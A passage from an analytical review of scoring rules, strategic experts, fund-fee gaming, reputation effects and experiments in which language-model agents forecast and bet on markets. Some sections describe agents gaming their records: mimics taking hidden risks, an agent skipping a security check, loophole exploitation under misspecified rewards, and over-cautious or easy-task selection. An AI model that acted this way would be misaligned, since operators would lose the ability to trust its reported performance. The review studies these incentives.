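where R is 1 minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls with their score relative to the rest, and the chances always sum to one. Because a forecaster can't change the others' scores, its chance of winning is a straight-line function of its own score, and honesty maximises both. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster expects to win with probability 0.505 by being honest and 0.499 by reporting 0.91. Dividing each score by the total of all scores would also give chances that sum to one, but the total depends on the outcome, and this would give forecasters a new reason to misreport.

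The drawback is that luck mostly decides the winner. With n forecasters, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning a single lottery, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. For a series of independent events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a lottery on each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of getting the prize then approaches 1 as the number of events grows, but slowly. Frongillo and colleagues consider one forecaster who is always certain and right, competing with others who are always certain and wrong. With 10,000 forecasters in all, the perfect one can expect to win four lotteries in 20,000 events, while the luckiest of the others typically wins about nine.

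Frongillo and colleagues propose choosing the winner at random with probability proportional to e^(η × total score), which is again exponential weighting. Honest reporting is then only approximately the best strategy. For η below one quarter, any report more than 4η from a forecaster's belief does worse than some other report, whatever the other forecasters do. With n forecasters, the number of events needed to find a nearly best one grows with ln n, as it would if everyone were honest, compared with n ln n for the lotteries.

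They conclude that strategic behaviour does no harm in this setting, but this ignores large constant factors. The table applies their formulas to finding, with 95% probability, a forecaster whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best.

| Forecasters | Events, if all are honest and the top score wins | Events, with exponential weights | Events, with a lottery on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 166,000 | 444,000 |
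| 10,000 | 2,400 | 258,000 | 68 million |

These numbers are enough to guarantee the result, and a real contest might need far fewer. But 0.1 is a wide margin, and narrowing it to 0.02 multiplies every number by 25.

The guarantees also assume that the events are independent. Witkowski and colleagues note that no contest could reliably find the best forecaster if every event were a copy of the first. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that the difficulty eases when forecasters see each outcome before predicting the next event, because they can take it into account.

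Balances raise the same issue as scores, because a prize for the richest trader in a play-money market rewards traders for maximising their chance of being richest. Witkowski and colleagues mention drawing the winner with probability proportional to final balance, so that traders maximise their expected balance instead. Traders then no longer need to finish first, but they can still have reason to take large risks, since maximising an expected balance can mean staking all of it, as in the earlier model of even-odds bets.

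### Experts who want influence

In a system that makes forecasts continuously, weight is itself the reward. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies experts who each want to maximise their expected weight after the next event. The system multiplies an expert's weight by a factor that depends on the report and the outcome. Honest reporting is always an expert's best strategy if and only if that factor is a proper scoring rule, and this remains true if experts collude to maximise their total weight.

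Weighted majority passes this test when it measures loss by the Brier score. It fails when it uses absolute loss, the distance between the report p and the outcome. For an expert with belief b, the expected absolute loss is

b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + (1 − 2b)p

This is a straight line in p, so the expert does best by reporting 0 or 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give the example of two experts with beliefs of 0.49 and 1. They report 0 and 1, which produces a tie, although their average belief is almost 0.75. The example matters in practice because the polling site FiveThirtyEight was at the time rating pollsters mainly by absolute error.

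Weighted majority's long-run absolute loss is at most twice the best expert's when experts are honest, but it can be four times the best expert's when they are self-interested. Roughgarden and Schrijvers found a proper scoring rule that lowers this limit to 2 + √2, or about 3.41, and a randomised method that lowers it to 2.62. They also proved that under absolute loss no natural algorithm, even a randomised one, can bring regret per round to zero over time.

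The obstacle is that the operator's measure doesn't match the experts' incentives. Under absolute loss, an expert who always says 0.5 does as well as one who is always certain and right half the time. A strictly proper rule has to favour the first, or experts who believe 0.5 would have no reason to say so. Weight can therefore move to experts who are no better by the operator's measure. The worst cases may be rare, though. In a simulation with ten experts and 200,000 rounds, the honest rules' total loss was within about 0.3% of the best expert's, compared with 14% for the standard rule.

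An operator who uses Brier scores avoids the mismatch but not every incentive to misreport. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that experts care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight gives nobody more influence. In their example, one expert believes the probability of an event is 0.5 and all the others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so the first expert's remaining weight is a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore gains by reporting a probability slightly above 0.5. With three experts and η at 0.5, the best report is about 0.533, but it adds less than 0.0002 to the expert's expected share.

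Kelly weights, which come from the logarithmic score, create a far stronger incentive. Suppose that an agent with a small weight w reports p when the price is m. If its belief is b, its expected new weight is

w × [bp/m + (1 − b)(1 − p)/(1 − m)]

This too is a straight line in p, so if b is even slightly above m, the best report is 1, and the agent loses all its weight if the event doesn't happen. An agent large enough to move the price exaggerates somewhat less. If it has half the weight and the rest of the group reports 0.5, a belief of 0.8 leads it to report 0.833, but a belief of 0.9 still leads it to report 1. A small agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its weight reports what it believes. The tight regret bound for Kelly weights therefore protects the operator only if agents maximise expected log weight, as a Kelly bettor does.

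Freeman and colleagues designed a rule that is honest for experts who maximise their expected share in the next round:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

An expert's new weight is linear in its own loss, as in the lottery, so any bounded proper score works. Regret over T rounds with n experts is at most 2√(T ln n). This bound grows with the number of rounds, unlike the log-loss bound for Kelly weights.

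The honest rule learns more slowly. If the forecasters who report 0.8 and 0.9 start with equal weights and the event doesn't happen, Kelly weights raise the first forecaster's share from 50% to 67%. The honest rule, with η at 0.1, raises it to 50.4%. For ten experts, the honest rule's regret is at most about 96 units of Brier loss over 1,000 rounds, or nearly 0.1 a round. Over 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 0.03 a round.

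An operator that delegates each task to one agent learns even less, because it sees only that agent's work. Freeman and colleagues handle this case with a version that sometimes picks an agent at random. Agents still do best by reporting their true beliefs, but the bound on regret grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T.

They tested the rules on predictions of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. The honest rule did almost exactly as well as ordinary multiplicative weights, but another standard method, which doesn't guarantee honest reporting, beat both. All the methods received the same recorded forecasts, so the tests measured how much accuracy is lost by using an honest rule but could not show how much is gained when the rule changes what people report.

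Experts who plan several rounds ahead are harder to keep honest. Freeman and colleagues found that such experts can sometimes gain by misreporting under their rule, but only by negligible amounts in the cases they examined. They also built a lottery-based method under which far-sighted experts do best by reporting honestly. It has no proven regret limit, and it did worse in the tests, especially with many experts. Frongillo and colleagues later showed that ordinary exponential weights can keep regret, measured against the best expert's true beliefs, to the order of √T even with far-sighted experts. They assume only that experts value being chosen in each round and avoid strategies that are always worse than some alternative. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) extended this line of work to systems that pick several experts at once.

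### Steady gains with a hidden risk

Short records rarely include rare events, so an agent can gain rank by reporting 0 for them. Suppose 20 unrelated events each have a 2% chance of happening. There is a 67% chance that none happens. If none does, an agent that reported 0 every time has a perfect Brier score and ranks above one that honestly reported 0.02.

Fund managers can use the same trick. Foster and Young (2010) showed in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that managers with no skill can capture a sizable part of the fees meant for skilled ones, even when investors postpone payment, reclaim past bonuses or penalize poor results.

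Suppose that a skilled manager earns 10% a year on a $100 million fund without risk, while the safe return is zero. An unskilled mimic instead takes a fair gamble each year, gaining 10% with probability 10/11 and losing everything with probability 1/11. Each manager receives 20% of the total profit after five years. The skilled manager's fund grows to $161 million, so the fee is $12.2 million. The mimic has a 62% chance of producing an identical record and earning the same fee, so its expected fee is $7.6 million. Its investors' expected loss is the same amount. Postponing the fee doesn't prevent this loss, and a mimic that fails has received no bonus to reclaim.

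For a penalty to cancel the mimic's expected fee, each manager would have to put up a $20 million deposit and forfeit it if the fund collapsed. But a skilled manager could have invested that $20 million at 10% a year and made $12.2 million, exactly as much as the fee, and so would have no reason to take the job. If managers may keep the deposit in the fund, it no longer deters the mimic, because the deposit becomes part of a fair gamble, on which the mimic loses nothing on average.

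Longer records separate skilled managers from mimics only slowly. With fair gambles, a mimic can multiply a fund by any factor G with probability 1/G, so a skilled manager is at most G times as likely as a mimic to achieve that growth. If one manager in ten is skilled and the rest are mimics, a perfect five-year record raises the probability of skill from 10% to 15%. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* concludes that no payment scheme can separate the two kinds of manager from past returns alone. Postponed bonuses and clawbacks need to come with transparency about what managers hold and how they trade.

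Some of these premises fit AI agents well. An agent's balance usually can't fall below zero, and its backer may be able to replace a ruined account with a new one. Many fund managers similarly close a fund after heavy losses and never have to earn the money back. A mimic also doesn't have to intend to deceive. Tomašev and colleagues argue that most present-day AI agents probably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified reward can still lead them to exploit loopholes. Training that rewards steady short-term gains could produce an agent that behaves like the mimic.

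Other premises fit AI agents less well. Operators can often see far more than returns, because they can log every bet, its odds and the steps that led to it. A gamble that loses everything one time in eleven would be obvious in such a log. The risk would be much less obvious if an agent skipped a security check to finish its work faster, because nobody knows how likely that is to cause a failure. Deposits may also work better on AI agents than on fund managers. If the deposit is made in credits that an agent can't use elsewhere, a skilled agent gives up no earnings by locking them up. If the deposit is a backer's money, however, the original problem remains.

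### When a good reputation makes an agent cautious

Reputation can also make agents avoid risk. In *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) model an expert who repeatedly advises clients on whether to take a risky action, such as having an operation. The expert is either competent or less competent and knows which. In each round, the expert gives advice after seeing a private signal about whether conditions are favourable. A client who goes ahead chooses how much effort to put in, and success requires both favourable conditions and effort. Everyone sees the result and revises their estimate of the expert's competence. If the expert advises against the action, there is no informative result, so the expert's reputation doesn't change.

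Lukyanov and Vlasova find that a competent expert recommends the risky action only when the signal is strong enough, and that the required strength tends to rise with the expert's reputation. Clients work harder for an expert they trust, so they are less able to blame a failure on their own lack of effort. Experts are more cautious when they care more about the future and bolder when they have better information.

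The result requires failures to be at least as informative about competence as successes. In the paper's worked example, competent experts' signals are more likely to be right than other experts' signals. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, a success multiplies the odds that the expert is competent by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The table uses these numbers for a simpler case that leaves out client effort and assumes the expert wants to maximize expected reputation (the probability that the expert is competent) after the next result.

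| Reputation now | After a success | After a failure | Chance of success needed to recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 6% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 90% | 93% | 69% | 87% |

The last column equals the success rate that clients expect from an expert with that reputation. An expert gains on average only by exceeding that rate, which rises with reputation. An expert with an 80% chance of success should therefore advise against the action if highly regarded, but recommend it if poorly regarded.

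This result is theoretical, and the paper proposes tests on surgeons and financial analysts but doesn't carry them out. The main theorem also makes a puzzling assumption, that the value of reputation is convex. This means each extra unit is worth more than the last, which would normally encourage gambling. But the outline of the proof describes convexity as diminishing returns, which is a property of concave functions. The same conclusion holds in the simplified case, where the value is neither convex nor concave, so the basic mechanism doesn't seem to depend on this assumption.

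### Choosing which tasks to take

Agents that choose their own work can protect their scores by avoiding hard tasks. Suppose a strong agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent succeeds on 90% and 30%. If four fifths of the strong agent's tasks are hard, its overall success rate is 67%. The weak agent can reach 90% by taking only easy tasks. The strong agent can reach 95% the same way, but then neither agent does the hard tasks.

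Proper scoring rules don't prevent this. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on a coin toss, while a less accurate forecaster who reports 85% for an event with a 95% chance has a better expected score of 0.0575.

The usual remedy is to compare agents with others on the same kind of task. If the average agent succeeds on 92% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, the strong agent's mixed workload puts it 12.6 percentage points above average. Taking only easy tasks would put it 3 points above, and the weak agent would be 2 points below. Measuring a forecaster's advantage over the market price works the same way. But the operator must sort tasks by difficulty, and an agent that has examined a task may know more about its difficulty than the operator does.

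Companies that build AI models make a similar choice when they decide what their models should be good at. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study a market in which users usually, but not always, pick the best model for each task. Many leaderboards rank models by winrate, which is how often users pick them. Donahue and Raghavan show that ranking by winrate can push companies to make their models alike, and they propose a weighted winrate that multiplies the chance of being picked by the value of the answer.

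An example based on their formulas shows why. An existing model is worth 3 to users on one task and 1 on another, and a newcomer has 5 units of value to divide between the two tasks. For each task, users pick a model with probability proportional to e^(its value on that task).

| Newcomer's value on each task | Average winrate | Weighted winrate, both tasks | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
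| 3.5 and 1.5 | 62% | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 0 and 5 | 51% | 4.9 | 7.8 |

Winrate favours a newcomer that is slightly better than the existing model at everything, even though users would benefit much more from a specialist. Weighted winrate favours the specialist, but to use it, a leaderboard needs users to rate how good an answer was as well as choose which one they preferred.

### What tips an agent towards boldness or caution

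Whether an agent benefits from taking risks depends on how its rewards rise with its rank. Suppose an agent has a score of 50 and can take a fair gamble that moves it 10 points up or down. If the operator gives all the important work to agents above 55, the gamble raises the agent's chance of getting some from zero to one half. If the operator instead dismisses every agent below 45, the gamble raises its chance of dismissal from zero to one half. Rewards are convex around the agent's position in the first system and concave in the second. A single cut-off can encourage agents just below it to gamble and agents just above it to play safe. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, had such a cut-off when it named its top 2% "superforecasters" and paid for them to attend a conference.

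How much risk an agent takes also depends on what it loses if it fails. *The economics of hedge funds* models a manager who is indifferent to risk but loses future income if the fund closes. After poor results, the manager takes less risk to keep the fund open, rather than gambling to recover the losses. The size of the effect depends on how much future income is at stake. If an agent earns one unit per round and expects to keep its position for another 20 rounds, a 5% risk of losing that position is an expected loss of one unit. If the operator plans to replace the agent after two rounds, the expected loss is only 0.1. Replacing models frequently may therefore lead agents to take more risk, as long as they or their backers respond to such incentives.

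Who chooses the tasks also matters. An agent can easily be cautious if declining risky work doesn't affect its record. If the operator assigns the work, the agent can't avoid hard tasks, although it can still take hidden risks in how it does them. Lukyanov and Vlasova suggest another way to counter excessive caution, which is to give the expert a bonus when a risky recommendation succeeds. The size of the bonus controls how often the expert recommends the risky action.

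Together, these incentives could let an agent that became prominent through luck keep its weight for a long time. A new agent with little weight has little to lose and may gamble. If it wins, it has a reputation to protect and may switch to safe work, which would not show how good it is. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, clients learn nothing about an expert who gives only safe advice.

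## What AI agents that forecast and bet have shown

Since 2025, several teams have had language models forecast real events and bet on them, so researchers can now rank the same agents by forecast score and by profit. The same agent often comes last in both rankings. The rankings differ more for the better forecasters, whose scores are close together but whose bets vary widely.

### When every agent bets the same amount

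Fixing the size of bets removes most of the effect of risk appetite. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports a test with fixed bets on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that draws its questions from the Kalshi exchange. The test covered 23 models and 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, three quarters of them in sports. All models received the same news and prices. For each contract, the betting rule put $1 on the side that looked like better value given the model's forecast. The table shows five of the models with 95% intervals. The return is the amount paid back per dollar bet, so 1 is break-even.

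| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Return | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 1 | 0.943 ± 0.042 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 2 | 0.864 ± 0.052 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 3 | 0.909 ± 0.101 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 4 | 0.883 ± 0.053 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 5 | 0.805 ± 0.040 | 5 |
| Market prices | 0.187 ± 0.006 | – | 0.899 ± 0.043 | – |

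The rankings have the same best and worst models but order the three in between differently. However, the intervals are too wide to conclude much from this. Claude Sonnet 4's return could plausibly lie between 0.81 and 1.01, a range that includes the estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini. The intervals for neighbouring Brier scores also overlap, although a paired comparison would separate the models better because they forecast the same events.

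Models that bet equal amounts can still take different risks. A dollar buys 1.25 contracts at 80 cents but 20 at 5 cents, so a model that often backs long shots has more variable returns. All five models lost money, including GPT-5, whose Brier score was slightly better than the market's.

### Real money on two exchanges

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models chose their own bets from the same 29 series of markets, and each could put no more than 15% of its account into any one market. All six lost money. The fourth column of the table can be calculated from the third and fifth.

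| Model | Settled positions won | Return to 14 February | Return after 14 February | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 51.9% | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.0% | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8% | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15.4% | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% |

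Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy, measured by how often a model's first purchase in a market turned out to be right, mattered most to its results. Position sizing came next, especially the ability to add to bets that later won. The amount of research a model did had no clear relationship with its results. These findings count against the simple view that risk-takers win. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, made the fewest trades, took relatively large positions and finished last.

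The evidence for accuracy is weaker than it looks, though. The share of positions won is not a proper score, because it ignores the price paid. Winning 30% of the time makes money on average if contracts cost 20 cents, but loses money if they cost 60. GLM-4.7 won fewer than a third of its settled positions and still lost the least money. The 700 settled positions average about 117 per model, so a typical win rate would have a standard error of nearly five percentage points even if the positions were independent. They weren't, since 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions were about the weather.

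The models' ranking also changed over time. The two models that lost most before mid-February lost least afterwards, perhaps partly because they traded less. Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead on 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions. Five days later it lost 9% of its account in under six hours, when several related positions settled against it. An operator who weighted models by wealth on 6 February would have given Grok 4.20 more weight just before that loss.

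Even the full 57 days would have barely changed the weights. If each model's weight were its share of the group's total wealth, GLM-4.7's weight would have risen from 16.7% to 18.4% and Grok 4.1 Fast's would have fallen to 15.2%.

From 9 February to 9 March, the same models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for markets. They lost 1.1% on average. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks, but that figure seems inconsistent with the table, where the average loss after 14 February is about 11%. The Polymarket average also includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which made no trades and whose return of zero was the best of the six. Grok 4.20 won the highest share of its settled positions, 71.4%, but came fifth with a loss of 1.85%.

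When every agent loses on average, a ranking by profit favors those that bet little. Large bets would do better in a market where the agents had an advantage, but the 15% limit would still prevent the all-or-nothing betting described earlier. Prediction Arena therefore provides little evidence about what happens when agents can stake everything.

Four newer models traded simulated money for three days in March. One gained 6.0% on Polymarket and another lost 10.1%, but three days are too few to tell skill from luck.

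### The World Cup: similar forecasts, different bets

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches, from 11 June to 19 July 2026. About a day before each match, every model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money at bookmakers' odds. The Brier scores below add up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss.

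| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Bets | Average stake | Return on stakes | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 73 | $21 | −18.1% | −$275 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 104 | $61 | +10.3% | +$650 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 55 | $27 | +8.0% | +$118 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 103 | $84 | +3.7% | +$322 |
| Bookmaker | 0.4688 | 0.807 | – | – | – | – |

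Claude has a slightly better Brier score than the other three models but the worst return. Gemini has the worst scores but the second-largest profit in dollars, because it bet about six times as much money as GPT-5.5.

All four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities closely followed the bookmaker's. But they differed in how often they bet against the favourite. Claude did so in 58% of its bets, GPT-5.5 in 36%, Gemini in 14% and Grok in 5%. These bets lost money for every model except Grok, which made only five of them.

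In this tournament, favourites won more often than their odds implied. Those with an implied chance of about 62%, for example, won 78% of the time. Betting a flat $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the models made. Much of the difference in profit between models therefore came from whether they happened to back favourites in a month when favourites did well.

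Wealth and forecast scores would have produced quite different weights, with Claude and Gemini swapping second and last place. If each model had started with $10,400, enough to cover the maximum bet on every match, and kept its winnings, the final wealth weights would have been 26.1% for Grok, 25.3% for Gemini, 24.8% for GPT-5.5 and 23.9% for Claude. Exponential weighting by log score, which gives the same weights as full Kelly betting among the four, would have produced about 45% for Grok, 33% for Claude, 14% for GPT-5.5 and 8% for Gemini.

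Neither set of weights is reliable after 104 matches. The standard error of the return, estimated from the hit rates and the average odds they imply, is roughly 14 percentage points for Claude and 8 for Grok, so even a gap of 28 points is weak evidence. The gap in log loss between Grok and Gemini is only 0.017 per match and could also easily be luck. Ding and colleagues warn against relying on the precise rankings.

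### How much risk language models take

Bell, Haghani and White (2026), in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, measured risk appetite more directly. They work for Elm Wealth, the wealth manager that ran the experiment, and Haghani also co-wrote the earlier coin-betting study. The models read the text of 15 *Wall Street Journal* front pages from 2008 to 2022, with any mention of market movements removed. They bet for or against US stocks and government bonds as if they had received each page a day early. They started with $1 million and could use leverage, which let them bet more than they owned. Each model played ten times.

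All the models showed knowledge of Kelly betting and gave excellent answers when asked how to bet on a biased coin. But in the trading game, they placed stock bets averaging 7 to 12 times their wealth. Their instructions were to act as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor, who Bell and colleagues argue would bet only a quarter to a half of the Kelly amount.

The fifth column, calculated from their figures, gives a rough estimate of how many times the Kelly amount each model bet, judged in hindsight. It is the standard deviation of the model's returns divided by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by that standard deviation. This works because, for modest returns, Kelly betting makes the standard deviation about equal to the Sharpe ratio.

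| Version | Model | Bets in the right direction | Average stock bet, as a multiple of wealth | Bets relative to Kelly | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Claude | 60.7% | 10.8 | 1.1 | $2.59 million |
| Basic | ChatGPT | 54.3% | 6.9 | 1.0 | $1.47 million |
| Basic | Grok | 48.8% | 11.9 | 2.7 | $0.97 million |
| Basic | Gemini | 42.3% | 11.7 | 15 | $0.49 million |
| High reasoning | Claude | 67.9% | 5.2 | 0.4 | $3.34 million |
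| High reasoning | ChatGPT | 62.6% | 6.1 | 0.8 | $2.76 million |
| High reasoning | Gemini | 55.3% | 14.6 | 3.4 | $0.53 million |
| After reading a book on bet sizing | Claude | 65.3% | 1.7 | 0.1 | $1.37 million |
| After reading a book on bet sizing | Gemini | 57.9% | 3.3 | 0.5 | $1.30 million |
| After reading a book on bet sizing | ChatGPT | 61.5% | 1.1 | 0.1 | $1.20 million |
| After reading a book on bet sizing | Grok | 46.8% | 2.2 | 0.4 | $1.12 million |

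The three entries that bet more than twice the Kelly amount lost money, and the other eight made money. This fits the theory set out earlier that betting twice the Kelly amount roughly cancels long-run growth. Bell and colleagues calculate that smaller bets would have turned both losses in the basic version into gains. Grok would have finished with $1.27 million if it had bet 60% less, and Gemini with $1.005 million if it had bet 90% less.

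In the first two versions of the game, the models ranked in the same order by wealth as by hit rate. The two rankings differed after the models read *The Missing Billionaires*, Elm's own book about sizing investments. Claude and ChatGPT became so cautious that Gemini finished with more money than ChatGPT, despite a lower hit rate, by making stock bets three times as large.

One change to the instructions cut the high-reasoning Gemini's average stock bet from 14.6 times its wealth to 3.3 times, while its hit rate hardly changed. How much risk these models take therefore seems to depend heavily on the prompt. If so, when an operator ranks agents by wealth, the ranking may partly reflect the prompts their developers wrote.

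The World Cup results also suggest that the amount of risk a model takes varies with the task. Gemini was among the boldest bettors in both experiments, but Claude bet about a fifth of the permitted amount on football and almost 11 times its wealth on stocks. Claude's football stakes fell slightly as its confidence rose, whereas Grok's closely tracked its confidence. The two studies used different versions of each model, so this comparison is only suggestive.

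The Elm experiment was small. The models tended to make similar bets each time they saw the same 15 days, so ten games gave much less information than ten independent trials would have. With 30 decisions, a coin-flipper would get 60% or more right about 18% of the time. The events also took place before the models' training ended. The experimenters told the models not to use market data and checked the reasoning of every model except Grok, but could not rule out that some models remembered what had happened.

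### How bet size changes the ranking

A study can isolate the effect of bet size by holding the forecasts fixed and varying the bets. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) did this in a replay of prediction-market data and found that rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk materially affected the results. The sample was modest, and the paper calls the findings preliminary.

Gu and colleagues provide an exact account of why profit and accuracy differ. Suppose a contract costs q, a forecaster believes p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the forecaster buys 2(p − q) contracts, with a negative number meaning a bet against the event, its profit before trading costs is

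2(p − q)(y − q) = [(q − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − q)²

The term in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the market in Brier score. The last term depends only on how far the forecaster disagrees with the price and is never negative. This is why, in the earlier example, a forecast of 0.9 made money at a price of 0.5 when the true chance was 0.6. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.08 worse than the market's, but the disagreement term is 0.16, so the expected profit is 0.08.

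They applied this rule to 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket. Some of the models are newer than those in the other studies. One author works for Kalshi's research arm. The simulation used historical buying and selling prices but assumed that bets didn't move them. The table shows five of the stronger agents, with all numbers as percentages of the money staked.

| Agent | From score advantage | From disagreement | Total return (95% interval) |
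|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 (17 to 43) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 (27 to 51) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 (14 to 41) |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 (2 to 33) |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 (−3 to 17) |

The three agents that beat the market on Brier score also earned the highest returns, which is evidence that profit can separate better forecasters from worse ones under a sensible betting rule. Within each group, though, disagreement matters more than the small differences in score. GPT-5.5 with prompt B made money despite being less accurate than the market. The results make AI forecasters as a group look better than they are, since these five are among the best of the 18 and most of the models lost money. The agents also covered different numbers of events, from 842 to 1,140, so they weren't all tested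 on the same set.

Full Kelly betting did much worse in the same simulation. The reported differences imply that four of the five agents lost almost their whole stake, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained more than 1,200%, with a very large margin of error. A wealth-weighted system would then have given GPT-5.6 Sol almost all the influence. Gu and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors in the models' probabilities, to which Kelly bets are very sensitive, but that is probably not the whole explanation. Three of the agents beat the market on log score, and the formula for Kelly wealth given earlier implies that such agents should profit if they bet on one contract at a time. The simulation may have placed many related bets together, so the result is a warning about implementing Kelly betting rather than evidence against the theorem.

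They also simulated four forecasters that had the same Brier score but disagreed with the market in different ways. The Brier-based rule returned 38% to 49% when that score was set above the market's, and lost 30% to 77% when it was set below. The forecaster whose departures from the price were mostly small earned the most in the first case and lost the most in the second.

In a live test, a Gemini 3 agent turned $200 into $361 in 26 days of trading on Kalshi, a gain of 80%. Leaving out its three best and three worst trades reduces the gain to 24%. An operator who weighted agents by balance would have greatly increased this agent's weight, largely because of a few trades.

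### When the models trade with one another

In most of these studies, the models bet at prices set by people. Weighting by wealth within a group of AI agents also depends on whether the agents learn from one another's trades. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three language-model traders separate pieces of private information that together settled a yes/no question. The traders took turns buying and selling for three to nine rounds, and a computer program quoted the price and adjusted it after each trade.

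The first wave, in January 2026, covered eight models and 1,772 markets at four levels of difficulty. The median final price implied a probability for the correct answer of almost 1 at the two easier levels, 0.73 at the third and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, at the hardest. Results didn't improve significantly when the traders could talk, had more rounds, were told to plan ahead or were given a summary of what had worked in earlier markets.

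Another 576 markets, run in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better at the three easier levels. At the hardest level they failed about as often, but more of the failures ended with a price near 0.5 instead of close to the wrong answer. This makes the price a better forecast, even though these markets still failed to combine their traders' information.

Galanis measured capability with a general index of test scores. More capable models earned more, and a given model earned less when the others in its group were more capable. Profit in these markets therefore partly reflects ability, but only relative to the other traders, so a balance earned in a weak group would overstate a model's value in a strong one.

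*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* comes closest to testing wealth dynamics, since its ten agents keep their balances from one question to the next. In the main experiment, all ten are copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now dated model. Over five trials, the market answered 67.6% of questions correctly (±5.2 points), compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. The copies made such similar mistakes that ten of them provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

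Carrying wealth forward couldn't help much here because the copies had no lasting differences in skill to select for. Any gap between their balances would come mainly from chance, the order of trading and the confidence each copy stated. Mixing two model families raised the effective number of forecasters to about 2.3. The paper's main results concern accuracy and shared errors, not which agents gained wealth.

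No published experiment seems to have weighted different current models' forecasts by their accumulated winnings for hundreds of rounds and reported which models gained influence. The studies of individual betting don't show this either. In Prediction Arena, the agents' balances carried over, but outside traders set the prices, so an agent that gained wealth had no greater say in any combined forecast. All the agents could also lose money together, which is impossible in a closed pool. In the World Cup study, each model could bet up to $100 per match, regardless of its past winnings.

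The records are also shorter than selection needs. According to the power analysis discussed earlier, it takes about 350 forecasts to detect even a fairly large advantage in Brier score. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five ways of organising copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 questions, and no difference between any two was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

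A direct test would put several models in a closed pool, give each both cautious and bold betting rules, and carry their balances through at least several hundred unrelated questions. It would need many independent runs, because one lucky agent can dominate a single run. Comparing the wealth-weighted forecast with equal-weighted and score-weighted forecasts would show whether giving the winners more influence made the forecast more accurate.

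## Credit, stake and ratings that do not track accuracy

Much of the work that AI agents do has no result that everyone can check, as a football match does, or none that arrives soon enough to help, so operators weight agents by credit, stake or ratings instead. An agent can gain any of these without being right, because credit depends partly on how well a task pays, stake partly on how much money the agent's backers have, and ratings partly on who the raters are.

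### Credit that rules pay one another

The computer scientist John Holland designed a credit economy that ran inside a single program. His learning classifier systems, introduced in 1976, consist of many if-then rules that compete to decide what the program does next. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) traces how the method of choosing among the rules changed.

In the version that became standard after 1980, each rule has a single number, its strength, which works as a balance of credit. At each step, every rule that fits the current situation makes a bid:

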